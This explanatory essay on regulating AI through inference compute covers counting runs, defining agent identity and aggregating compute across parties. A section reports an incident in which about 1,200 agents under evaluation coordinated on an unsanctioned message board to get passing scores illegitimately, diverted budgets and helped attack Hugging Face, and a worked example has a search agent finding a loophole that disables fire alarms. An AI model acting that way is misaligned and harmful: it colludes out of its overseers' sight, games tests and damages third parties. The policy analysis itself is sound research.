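# Accounting for inference compute when many parties run the same AI agent

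## What inference compute is and why regulators would count it

Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained AI model, while training compute is the computation used to produce it. Engineers measure both in floating-point operations, or FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. A FLOP total is an amount of work, while a chip's rating in FLOP per second is a speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares the total to the distance a car has travelled and the rating to how fast it goes.

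Laws that use computation to identify powerful AI systems have so far been based on training compute. Developers have since learned to get better results from a trained model by letting it compute for longer when it runs, which raises the question of whether the law should count inference compute as well. One difficulty is that many people can run the same AI system at once, each using a modest amount of compute, with nobody able to see the total. Takayuki Osogami (2025) raised this in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* as one of four objections to regulating AI by its inference compute.

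### Terms

Training a language model means adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until the model predicts text well. The trained weights are stored as a file. Inference is running the trained model. Each time somebody gives it an input, hardware applies the weights to that input and produces output one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

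A single inference takes little compute, but a widely used model runs a great many of them. For GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate of 3 × 10^23 FLOP for training and 3 × 10^11 for one inference, so a trillion inferences use as much compute as the training did. Popular models do reach such volumes. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) collects company estimates, all from before ChatGPT, of the share of machine-learning work that went to inference: 60 per cent of the energy at Google, 80 to 90 per cent according to the chipmaker NVIDIA, and 90 per cent at Amazon's cloud business.

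An agent is a model together with the software, tools and memory that let it pursue a task over many steps. A run is one attempt by an agent at a task, from start to end, and may involve thousands of inferences. The party is the person or organisation that starts and controls the run, and the host is whoever operates the hardware it uses. A firm that rents machines from a cloud company to run an agent is a party, and the cloud company is its host. A hobbyist who runs an agent on their own powerful workstation is both. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its weights and run them on suitable hardware, there may be many parties and hosts, and the developer may not know who they are.

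### The cost of one run

Inference compute is usually estimated at two FLOP per active parameter per token. Parameters are roughly the model's weights, and the model performs one multiplication and one addition with each active parameter for every token it processes. Some models use only part of their weights for each token, and only the weights used count as active. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, all active, so the estimate is 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP per token, which is close to the published figure for one inference.

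In a hypothetical run, an agent built on an open-weight model with 40 billion active parameters reads and writes a total of 10 million tokens. The run uses 2 × (40 × 10^9) × 10^7, or about 8 × 10^17 FLOP. A single data-centre chip sustaining 10^14 FLOP per second would finish the work in a little over two hours.

The two-FLOP rule leaves out most of the compute used by attention, the operation by which a model relates each new token to the earlier ones in its context (the text available to it at that moment). Comparing tokens with one another uses no weights, so a count based on weights misses it, and the compute it takes grows with the length of the context. In a standard transformer, the design behind most current language models, these comparisons take roughly 4 × layers × width × context length FLOP for each token, where the width is how many numbers the model uses to represent a token.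 If the invented model has 60 layers and a width of 7,500, which is about right for 40 billion parameters, the comparisons take as much compute as the entire two-FLOP estimate at a context of about 44,000 tokens, and more than double that estimate at 100,000 tokens. Many newer models use forms of attention that need less compute, so no single correction fits every model.

Caching, by contrast, lowers the figure. An agent usually sends the model its entire history again at every step, but a host that has stored the intermediate results for the old part needs to compute only the new part. Suppose the history grows by 1,000 tokens at each of 100 steps. The model processes about 5 million tokens without a cache but only 100,000 with one. The output is the same, but the compute differs by a factor of about fifty. A party that counts the tokens it sent and a host that counts the operations its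 chips performed can honestly report very different amounts for the same run. In the invented example, the 10 million tokens are those the hardware actually processes, and the figure of 8 × 10^17 FLOP is accurate only to an order of magnitude.

### Why compute appealed to regulators

The case that Sastry and colleagues make for governing AI through compute has two parts. Compute matters, because models have grown more capable as developers trained them with more of it; the amount behind notable systems had been doubling about every six months. And compute is a practical thing to govern, more so than data, algorithms or talent, because of four properties:

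- *Detectability.* A large AI supercomputer holds tens of thousands of specialised chips and draws up to dozens of megawatts, in buildings that can cover several football fields.
- *Excludability.* Whoever possesses a chip can keep others from using it, whereas a published algorithm or a leaked set of weights spreads at almost no cost.
- *Quantifiability.* Inspectors can count chips, and each chip has a known speed, memory and bandwidth.
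- *Supply chain concentration.* One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch firm, builds.

These properties belong to hardware in bulk and apply only partly to inference. Training a frontier model requires a supercomputer, but running the invented agent once requires only enough chips to hold the model and a few hours on them, which a satellite image or an electricity bill would not reveal. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that a single copy of a model needs so little compute that finding the computers it runs on is extremely difficult, and that compute governance will be less effective for small deployments, especially when the weights are freely available. They think it can still show which actors have the largest capacity for inference. They also recommend that regulators leave small-scale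 computing alone, partly to protect privacy, which would deliberately exempt most individual runs.

Any accounting depends on quantifiability. Sastry and colleagues distinguish between measuring what a set of chips can do and measuring how much compute went into a particular AI system. An inventory of chips provides only the first measurement. It shows the maximum number of operations a data centre could have performed in a month, but not how they were divided among customers, agents or runs. The choice of unit also affects what is counted. Pistillo and colleagues point out that the American threshold counted both integer and floating-point operations, while the European threshold refers only to floating-point operations. Engineers often convert a finished model to integer arithmetic to make it cheaper to run, so an inference rule written in FLOP alone might leave much of the work uncounted.

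### Thresholds that stop at training

Under Article 51(2) of the European Union's 2024 AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must then assess and mitigate systemic risks, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and see to its cybersecurity. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Toby Ord notes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) that California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law, also uses 10^26.

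Neither the European threshold nor the revoked American one counts the compute used to run a model after it is deployed. The recital that explains the European figure does cover more than the main training run, including fine-tuning, synthetic data generation and anything else meant to improve the model "prior to deployment". Inference that a developer runs to write training text for a model's successor therefore counts towards the successor's total, while the same amount of inference run by a customer isn't counted at all. The invented agent would need 12.5 million runs to use 10^25 FLOP, and a regulator applying Article 51(2) would add none of that compute to the model's total.

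The American order also required reports on large computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that threshold could in principle complete 125 of the hypothetical runs every second. The reports would have given the government each cluster's location and total computing power, but no record of which agents ran on it or for whom.

European rules do take some account of inference. Ord notes that developers must consider inference compute under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which details what the Act requires of the most advanced models. This affects how a developer assesses a model, but it does not add up the compute that the model's users later use.

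### Ord's argument against relying on training compute

Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argues that more inference can make a model trained below a compute threshold perform as well as models trained above it. He draws on research finding that, at current margins, ten times as much inference on a task improves performance about as much as three to ten times as much pre-training, the initial and largest phase of training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), an earlier version of the argument, gives a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in inference is equivalent to adding 0.7 orders of magnitude to a model's pre-training compute. Under this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold, gains 2.8 orders of magnitude when given 10,000 times its usual inference. It then performs roughly like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, a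 hundred times the threshold.

A party can reserve the extra inference for a few tasks that matter to it. Ord suggests that increasing inference by a factor as high as 100,000 becomes conceivable on those tasks.

Ord himself raises the main caveat, which is that current techniques for using more inference often reach a plateau where additional compute brings no improvement, and getting past it takes substantial research and engineering. An older model given 100,000 times the inference might waste most of it. The benefit also depends on the task, and is greatest where a solution can be checked objectively, as in mathematics and programming. On the other hand, Ord observes that OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model at the time. Because o3 and o1-mini are different models, the comparison is better evidence that a well-prepared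 system can use a great deal of inference than that any given model will gain three orders of magnitude when someone pays for more.

In February 2025, Ord wrote that inference scaling "threatens to break this entire approach" of training thresholds. By October he said only that it complicated the approach. He added that regulators need not abandon it, since heavily trained models also gain from extra inference and the most capable systems will probably still be the ones with the most compute behind them. The October position seems better supported, but keeping the thresholds still leaves a gap just below each one, which *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, also describes. A developer can combine a training run below the threshold with heavy inference and reach frontier-level capabilities without coming under the stricter rules.

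The invented agent falls into that gap. Osogami cites a common rule that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token of training data. If the developer of the invented model trained its 40 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, training took 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the European threshold of 10^25. By Ord's rule of thumb, somewhat more than four times the usual inference would bring the model level with one trained at that threshold, and a hundred times would bring it level with one trained on about 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Ord's rule is far too rough for a court to rely on, but a hundredfold increase over the invented run is still only 8 × 10^19 FLOP, which many companies could buy.

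### Osogami's objections to counting inference

If inference can substitute for training, the obvious remedy is to regulate inference compute too, but Ord doubts that this would be simple. The existing thresholds are meant to cover dangerous models, while a threshold that included inference would depend on how someone uses a model. He suggests a lower training threshold for models prepared for heavy inference as a possible compromise.

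Osogami, who works at IBM Research in Tokyo, goes further. His is a position paper, concerned with agents that plan over long periods and with risks as severe as human extinction, and it favours limits on how long an agent may act without human involvement. He allows that limits on inference compute may work for some agents. For advanced ones he considers them insufficient, for four reasons:

1. Researchers know much less about how performance grows with inference compute than about how it grows with training compute, and the relationship varies with the method, the task and the model.
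2. Several entities may run the same agent in parallel, whether they collaborate or act independently, and possibly without knowing of each other.
3. It is not always clear what a single run is, because an agent can store the results of one run and use them in another.
4. An agent that goes on learning while in use blurs the line between inference and training.

Osogami discusses several entities running the same agent in parallel in one short paragraph, without figures. His example is an agent that reasons by Monte Carlo tree search, a partly random search that tries many possible sequences of steps and favours those that have scored well. Because of the randomness, running the agent at more entities makes it more likely that at least one of them solves the task, but also that at least one finds a loophole that violates a critical constraint.

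Further experiments could in time produce reliable scaling laws for inference, but these would not solve the problem of parallel running, which arises because the information about total compute use is spread across many parties. Suppose a thousand parties each run the invented agent once. Together they use 8 × 10^20 FLOP, but no party's own records show more than 8 × 10^17. If each runs the agent on its own hardware, no host's records show more than that either.

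To hold such an agent to a limit, a regulator needs compute accounting, which means measuring compute, attributing it to parties and adding it up so that the regulator can apply a rule. The regulator must first define which copies are the same agent and where one run stops and the next begins, because otherwise nobody can count the runs. It also needs some idea of what divided runs achieve together, because a thousand short attempts may achieve more or less than one long attempt that uses the same total compute. The parties or their hosts then have to supply records. Attribution determines which party is responsible for each amount in those records, and aggregation combines the amounts across runs, accounts and parties into one total. The regulator can then set a threshold, above which legal duties begin, or a cap, which nobody may exceed, and check whether the parties are complying.

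## Deciding what counts as one agent and one run

A compute total depends on which runs it includes. If the thousand parties' copies of the invented agent count as one agent, that agent has used 8 × 10^20 FLOP, but if each copy counts as a separate agent, none has used more than 8 × 10^17 FLOP. This thousandfold difference comes entirely from the definition of an agent, since the chips do the same work either way.

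Choosing a definition is harder because the parties may change their copies. One party may fine-tune its copy, training the model a little further on its own data. Another may connect its copy to different tools, or leave it running for months while it builds up a memory of past work. The regulator then has to decide whether these are still copies of one agent.

### Four tests of sameness

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) treat each running instance of an agent as a distinct agent because each has its own context, even if many instances run from one specification of model, software and tools. They also describe agents' identities as transient.

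That way of counting suits their purpose of tracing failures that arise when agents interact. It is of little use for compute accounting, because an agent that exists only while it runs cannot accumulate more compute than one run uses. A regulator who wants totals has to group instances, and could do so by weights, by weights and software together, by memory, or by goal or instructions.

Suppose two copies of the invented agent start out identical and then differ in one respect only. Whether they still count as the same agent depends on the test:

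| Test | After fine-tuning one copy | After giving one copy different tools | After the copies build different memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights | Different | Same | Same |
| Same weights and software | Different | Different | Same |
| Same memory | Same | Same | Different |
| Same goal or instructions | Same | Same | Same |

The **same-weights** test is the simplest of the four, because a regulator can apply it by comparing two files. It is also easy to evade, since any fine-tuning changes the weights. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, fine-tuning the invented model on a million tokens takes 6 × (40 × 10^9) × 10^6, or 2.4 × 10^17 FLOP. With less than a third of the compute of one run, a party would have a new agent with no past compute counted against it.

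The regulator could instead group all models descended from the same original weights. That would deal with fine-tuning, but it would combine the compute of everyone who builds on a popular open-weight model into one total, whether they use it to translate recipes or look for flaws in software. It would still miss distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. The smaller model can gain the larger one's abilities without sharing any of its weights or needing extra inference. *The Inference Gap* leaves distillation to separate rules on disclosing where a model came from.

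Identical weights don't guarantee identical abilities either, since one party may allow its copy far more inference per task than another does.

**Same weights and software.** This test accounts for the effect of tools on what an agent can do. *The Inference Gap* describes a hypothetical cybersecurity agent whose model seems safe when evaluated alone on a standard budget, but becomes a greater concern once it can execute code and search the web. But software changes all the time. If every update or additional tool creates a new agent, a party can reset its total by adding something as minor as a calculator. If only important changes create a new agent, somebody has to decide which changes are important, and developers will have reasons to dispute the decision.

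The **same memory** test is more useful if it asks whether two agents read from and write to the same store than if it requires their memories to be identical. Requiring identical memories would count all new agents with empty memories as one agent, whatever models they ran on, and would count two copies of the invented agent as different agents as soon as each saved its first note. Asking about a shared store picks out agents that can build on one another's work, including agents with different weights. However, it would also group together agents run by strangers if they happened to consult and edit the same public database.

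One test counts AI systems as the same agent if they have the same goal or instructions. Under this test, a party cannot keep compute out of a total by fine-tuning a model or giving it new tools. A regulator concerned with how much compute the world devotes to one dangerous task would naturally choose it. However, the test would group together a thousand strangers' runs if they asked unrelated models to prove the same theorem, and would separate copies that one party had assigned to different parts of a single project. Instructions are also easy to reword, and agents do not always follow them.

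The choice depends on what the regulator wants the total for. Reid and colleagues warn that a flaw in one specification can recur in every instance, so that many agents fail in the same way at once. Grouping by weights and software would show how widely such a flaw had spread. If the regulator is worried that many runs may build towards one dangerous result, the looser memory test works better because it tracks results from one run to the next. That test is much harder to apply than comparing files, because the regulator has to know what each agent read and wrote.

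### Results that outlast a run

It is also hard to say where a run ends if an agent saves something that another run uses, which is Osogami's third objection. A different agent may retrieve the stored result, possibly with no indication that it came from an earlier run. Osogami extends the point to retrieval augmentation, the practice of giving a model documents looked up for the task, because any of those documents may have taken a lot of computation to produce.

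Suppose one party gives the invented agent a hundred times its usual compute for a hard planning problem. The run takes 8 × 10^19 FLOP, and the party publishes the solution in an online library, where nothing shows how much compute it took. Months later, another party runs its own copy of the agent on a similar problem. The copy finds the published solution and adapts it in an ordinary run of 8 × 10^17 FLOP.

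The simplest way to account for the second run is to count only its own 8 × 10^17 FLOP. This accurately records what the second party's hardware did, but it is one per cent of what the first party needed for much the same result. The first run would exceed a cap of 10^19 FLOP per run, while the second would not. The cap might not even apply to the first run if it took place in a country without such a rule.

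The regulator could instead add all the compute used to produce the published solution to the second run, making 8.08 × 10^19 FLOP. That gives a fair idea of the compute behind the result, but such figures can't be added together. If a hundred parties reuse the solution, their accounts add up to 8.08 × 10^21 FLOP. The real total, which counts the original run once plus the hundred later runs, is 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP, so the sum is about fifty times too high.

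Dividing the original compute among those who reuse the solution avoids double counting. With a hundred users, each adds 8 × 10^17 FLOP to the compute of its own run. But each user's share depends on how many others use the solution. The first user's account would start with the full 8 × 10^19 FLOP and shrink as others downloaded the file, so a regulator could hardly base a penalty on it.

To total the compute used, it makes most sense to count each operation once, in the run that performed it. This total doesn't show how much earlier work a given run could start from, so the regulator would also need a separate record of which runs used which earlier results. Keeping that record requires stored results to include information about their origin, and an ordinary web page or code library includes none about the compute used to produce it.

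Reuse also lets a party choose how large its runs appear. If the agent in the expensive run saves its notes at regular intervals and restarts from them each time, the same 8 × 10^19 FLOP can be recorded as a hundred ordinary runs.

### Agents that learn from their own search

An agent can also store what it has learned in its weights. Osogami describes an agent that reasons by Monte Carlo tree search and uses a language model for each step. Once the search has found a good sequence of steps, the agent may fine-tune the model to produce the whole sequence in one step. He compares this to the way people first work something out slowly and later do it by intuition. The agent no longer has to search for what it has learned and can use search for harder problems instead.

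In the invented example, suppose the agent faces ten tasks of the same kind, each needing a search of 8 × 10^19 FLOP. Without learning, the ten tasks take 8 × 10^20 FLOP. If the agent instead searches once, fine-tunes on the result for 2.4 × 10^17 FLOP, and completes the other nine tasks in ordinary runs of 8 × 10^17 FLOP each, the total is about 8.7 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly a ninth as much.

These savings are hypothetical, and Osogami presents such agents as a likely development rather than something he has measured. Still, the example shows how a count of inference compute could mislead a regulator who uses compute as a sign of capability. The compute per task would fall by 99 per cent while the agent remained just as capable. For an agent of this kind, a low figure might mean only that the heavy computation happened earlier.

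It is also unclear whether the search counts as inference or training. The agent ran it as inference, but it became part of producing new weights once the agent trained on the outcome. The European rules count inference meant to improve a model before deployment, but this agent is already deployed when it searches. The same question arises on a larger scale when parties pool their inference to make training data.

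Continual learning is a particular problem for the same-weights test. If the agent fine-tunes itself after every task, the test counts it as ten agents over the ten tasks. It assigns the compute-heavy search to the first agent and little more than 10^18 FLOP to each of the nine successors, even though they are at least as capable. A rule that followed the lineage of the weights would count all ten as one agent, but it would bring back the problem with popular open-weight models.

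### Separate runs that became joint work

In July 2026, many separate runs at OpenAI turned into something close to a single project. The company was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and intended each agent to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of these agents began using an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI systems, wrote the report after two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI.

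Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents shared their findings and divided up the work, most of which aimed at getting passing scores illegitimately. During its active periods, one agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 runs, METR found that nine had at some point taken on work directly or indirectly from that agent.

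Some agents went further and risked their own tasks to run experiments whose results might help the others. Some recruited for these experiments by looking for agents with little of their budget left. A ledger organised by task would record such a run's compute under the task OpenAI had assigned, even though the agent was by then spending it on something else.

It is uncertain how much the agents gained by working together. OpenAI writes that they could "pool work and computing power across separate evaluations" and that this amplified their capabilities well beyond those of any one agent. METR, more cautiously, thinks the group reached several milestones that even a very long run by a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached. But it adds that judging how hard those milestones were would take further experiments, and that some of the coordination may have been a distraction.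 During the period METR examined, the agents never found the general method of fooling the scorer that they were looking for.

The four tests give very different accounts of the episode:

- By weights, there were at least two agents, because an internal research model did most of the work and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Each total would include runs that never came across the board, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of runs.
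- By weights and software, the count would be at least as high, and any difference in the tools OpenAI provided would raise it further.
- By assigned task, agents with different tasks would remain separate even while they worked on the same attack.
- By shared memory, in the looser sense, the runs that used the board would count together whatever model they ran on.

Grouping by shared memory fits the events best, but it doesn't settle how to count the compute an agent used before it found the board. An agent that worked alone for a day and then posted its findings was sharing the results of that day's compute.

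OpenAI ran all of these agents and could collect their transcripts, so the incident is not an example of many parties running the same agent. Even so, the company was slow to recognise that the agents were working together. By OpenAI's account, an internal team saw agents using a message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. On 20 July, a week after the end of the period METR studied, the company linked the attack on Hugging Face to its agents.

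METR could not have told from compute records alone which runs belonged together. It had to work from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that METR delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. A regulator doing the same across a thousand parties would need to see what every party's agents had read and written, which is far more intrusive than asking each party for a FLOP total.

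### Failed attempts and the cost of a solution

Failed runs use compute too, and whether they belong in the total depends on what the total is meant to measure. *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, provides unusually good figures on failed runs. It has 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026. To solve one, an AI system must prove or disprove it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs.

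In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave each of five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. The researchers then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the agent's set-up, which brought its total to five. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports these later results separately, and Astra's score of 3 per cent counts only the two solutions found within the fixed budget.

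Adamczewski and Bloom put the cost of the benchmark run at roughly $20,000 and the cost of all attempts at over $220,000. They also list what each successful attempt cost:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The fourteen successful attempts cost about $4,600 altogether, or about 2 per cent of the money spent. If only those attempts count, a solution cost between $47 and $1,384. Adamczewski and Bloom themselves calculate an expected cost of about $10,000 per solution under the fixed budget. If all attempts count, the five solved problems cost at least $44,000 each.

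Each of these figures is correct, but they measure different costs. The $617 is the cost of producing the proof in the successful attempt on problem 571. Someone willing to keep trying until that problem was solved should also expect to pay for failures, so the two failed attempts on it seem to belong in the cost. Epoch AI also made 172 attempts on 56 other problems without solving any. Those attempts contributed nothing to the proof of problem 571, but they belong in an estimate of what it costs to solve some problem on the list, because nobody knew beforehand which problems would be solved.

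A regulator that caps a party's total compute has to count every failed run, because failed runs use compute too. An estimate of how much compute an agent needs to solve a given problem should leave out failed runs on unrelated problems. Whether it should include failed runs on the same problem depends on how the chance of success changes with repeated runs.

Successful runs can also duplicate each other's arguments. On a first reading, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that the six disproofs of problem 74 contained three distinct arguments, and that the two disproofs of problem 1 were essentially the same. Some of the compute therefore went into finding the same argument again, although every run would count in full towards a total.

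This record's count of attempts leaves out those cut short by infrastructure failures, although they also used compute. The researchers also measured Astra's spending at an older model's prices, because OpenAI had not yet published the new ones. The real prices were about twice as high, so attempts that stopped at the nominal $300 limit had actually spent $545 to $572, and the benchmark run cost roughly $37,000 instead of $20,000. The number of operations was the same at either price, which is a good reason not to treat dollars as a measure of FLOP.

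Still, Epoch AI could say which attempts it had made because it chose the problems in advance, set the limits and ran everything itself. Adamczewski and Bloom complain that solutions announced outside such an experiment are "a numerator without a denominator". Epoch AI asks how many people have tried to solve Erdős problems with AI, and which models and how much inference compute they used, but accepts that a full answer is impossible because anyone can try. AI companies have disclosed little about the experiments behind their best-known results.

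By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, with or without AI. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. Once public, these proofs may enter the training data of later models, which could then reproduce them with very little compute. Epoch AI can correct for this by leaving out problems solved before a model's training cutoff. A regulator looking at a run that produces a difficult proof with little compute would first have to find out that an earlier solution existed.

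## Working out what divided runs achieve together

Whether to count the compute used by earlier failed runs toward a solution depends on how the chance of success grows with repeated runs. This also affects whether a regulator should worry as much about compute spread over many parties as about the same amount used by one party. The concern should be equal for some tasks, but for others one long run can do what a thousand short runs cannot.

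### The chance of at least one success

Suppose each run of an agent solves a task with probability p, and the runs are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the chances of another. Each run fails with probability 1 − p, so all k runs fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) derives the same expression for a language model that attempts one problem repeatedly.

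The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that p is the same for all of them. It contains no term for who starts a run or whose hardware it uses.

In the invented example, let the agent solve a certain hard task in one run out of a thousand, so that p = 0.001:

| Runs | Compute (FLOP) | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 × 10^17 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 8 × 10^19 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 8 × 10^20 | 63% |
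| 3,000 | 2.4 × 10^21 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 8 × 10^21 | over 99.9% |

A thousand runs produce one success on average, but the chance of at least one success is only 63 per cent, because some batches of a thousand contain two or three successes and others contain none.

Suppose ten parties make 100 runs each. Each party spends 8 × 10^19 FLOP and has a 9.5 per cent chance of success. All ten fail with probability (0.999^100)^10 = 0.999^1000, so the chance that at least one succeeds is still 63 per cent. The same is true if a thousand parties make one run each. If some parties have better copies than others, the chance that every run fails is the product of the individual runs' failure chances, but the result still depends only on which runs took place.

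Under these assumptions, a regulator needs the total across all parties to estimate how likely somebody is to solve the task. A regulator who used only one party's records would estimate the chance at 9.5 per cent.

### More searches, more loopholes

The agent in Osogami's example reasons by Monte Carlo tree search, which Chaslot, Winands and van den Herik (2008), in *Parallel Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, divide into four phases. A program repeats them until its time runs out:

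1. *Selection.* The program starts from the present position and follows branches that have scored well, until it reaches a point it has not yet explored.
2. *Expansion.* It adds one or more possible next steps there.
3. *Simulation.* It continues from the new step to the end, choosing partly at random, and notes the result.
4. *Backpropagation.* It uses that result to update the average score of every step on the path.

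Chaslot and his co-authors were writing about the board game Go, where each step is a move, whereas each step in Osogami's agent is part of a plan. Because the simulations are partly random, two parties that give identical agents the same task can get different plans.

Suppose many parties ask such an agent to cut a warehouse's electricity bill while leaving the fire alarms on, but the agent's score measures only the bill. A plan that switches off the alarms then scores better than any permitted plan. Osogami calls this solving the task "super-optimally". Once a search finds the loophole, selection keeps returning it to that branch because the branch scores well.

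Suppose one run in 1,000 finds the best permitted plan and one in 5,000 finds the loophole (both rates are invented). After 1,000 runs, the chance that someone has found the best plan is 63 per cent and the chance that someone has found the loophole is 18 per cent. After 3,000 runs the figures are 95 and 45 per cent, and after 10,000 they are almost 100 and 86 per cent. The later runs add little to the chance of success but keep raising the chance that someone breaks a constraint. Parties in contact with one another could stop as soon as one of them had a good plan, but parties that aren't in contact would keep searching.

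### Separate searches and shared searches

Parties in contact can also let their agents build a single search tree, so that each search can use the others' scores. Chaslot and colleagues compared this with separate searches in their program Mango, which played Go on a 13 × 13 board against another program, GNU Go. Mango had one second per move and ran on up to 16 processor cores, with one thread on each. In the separate version, each thread built its own tree, and at the end the program added up the scores for each possible first move across the trees. In the shared version, all threads worked on one tree and locked parts of it to avoid overwriting each other's results.

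They measured the benefit as a "strength-speedup", which is how many times longer a single thread would have to think to play equally well. With 16 threads they found:

| Method | Simulated games, relative to one thread | Strength-speedup | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thread, for comparison | 1 | 1 | 26.7% |
| Separate trees, added up at the end | 16 | 14.9 | 56.5% |
| Shared tree, locked as a whole | 4.0 | 2.6 | 36.5% |
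| Shared tree, locked in parts | 8.0 | 3.3 | 39.9% |
| Shared tree with "virtual loss" | 9.1 | 8.5 | 49.9% |

Virtual loss temporarily lowers the score of a branch while one thread is exploring it, which steers the other threads elsewhere. Even with virtual loss, the shared tree did worse than separate trees, apparently because the threads spent so much time waiting for one another. The two methods did equally well per simulated game, with a gain of about 0.93 for each game's worth of work.

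With four threads, separate trees gave a speedup of 6.5, more than the number of threads. Chaslot and colleagues suspected that a single search tended to get stuck on moves that looked good early, and that starting several searches separately made this less likely. They expected the advantage to shrink with more thinking time. On a smaller board, the two methods performed about equally.

Later work favoured sharing a search tree. *Structured Parallel Programming for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2017) describes an analysis in which a Go program using a shared tree on four to eight threads beat the same program using separate trees on 64 cores. *Learning to Play* (2026) also describes shared search as more efficient, though it requires more communication, and notes that independent searches together explore more of the tree. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) points out that separate searches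 build trees of the same size, which are identical in expectation. A thousand parties searching separately may explore different branches, but each search goes about as deep as a single search would.

These results come from board games on closely connected processors, so the speedups may not carry over to language-model agents run by different companies. But they do show that the same hardware time can produce very different results depending on how searches exchange information. Parties that don't know each other exchange none, and cannot even add up their scores at the end as Mango did.

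### Shared blind spots

Runs of the same model can fail for the same reason. If the model lacks knowledge that a task requires, every copy lacks it, and repeating the run doesn't help.

Suppose the invented agent faces two equally common kinds of case. It succeeds with p = 0.002 on one kind and cannot succeed on the other, so the average is still 0.001. If parties make 1,000 runs on one case drawn at random, the chance of at least one success is half of 1 − 0.998^1000, or 43 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if every case had p = 0.001. More runs cannot raise the chance above 50 per cent.

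A party that makes only 100 runs has a 9.1 per cent chance under these conditions, compared with 9.5 per cent if all cases are alike. It could hardly detect the difference from its own results. The error becomes large only when a regulator extrapolates from one party's success rate to all parties' combined runs.

Experiments show how large it can be. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, had language models attempt the same problems up to 10,000 times and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved. The tasks included school and competition mathematics, programming contests (CodeContests) and real software faults (SWE-bench Lite), where they stopped at 250 attempts. If all problems in a set were equally hard for a model, the formula would predict its coverage from its success rate on a single attempt. The predictions come out far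 too high:

| Model and task | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Coverage if all problems were equally hard | Coverage observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 250 | almost 100% | 56% |
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests | 0.02% | 10,000 | about 86% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-160M, MATH | 0.27% | 10,000 | almost 100% | 57% |

Repetition still helped a great deal. DeepSeek's 56 per cent exceeded the best single-attempt result on SWE-bench Lite at the time, which was 43 per cent. Five attempts with DeepSeek also solved more of the faults than one attempt with GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at less than a third of the cost. These models are now old, but a regulator who ignored weak agents in 2024 because of their poor single-attempt results would have underestimated them.

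Eight models from the Pythia family, the largest with 12 billion parameters, solved no CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models had seen too little code in training. But an agent with a success rate of 3 in 10,000 would still fail 10,000 times in a row about 5 per cent of the time, so a long record of failure on one problem does not prove that the agent cannot solve it.

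*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* explains why coverage grows slowly. The chance of failing a single problem shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula implies, but the average chance of failure across a set of problems shrinks much more slowly. This is because the problems still unsolved after many attempts are mostly those with very low success rates. Epoch AI's attempts on the Erdős conjectures fit this pattern, succeeding every time on two problems and never on most of the others.

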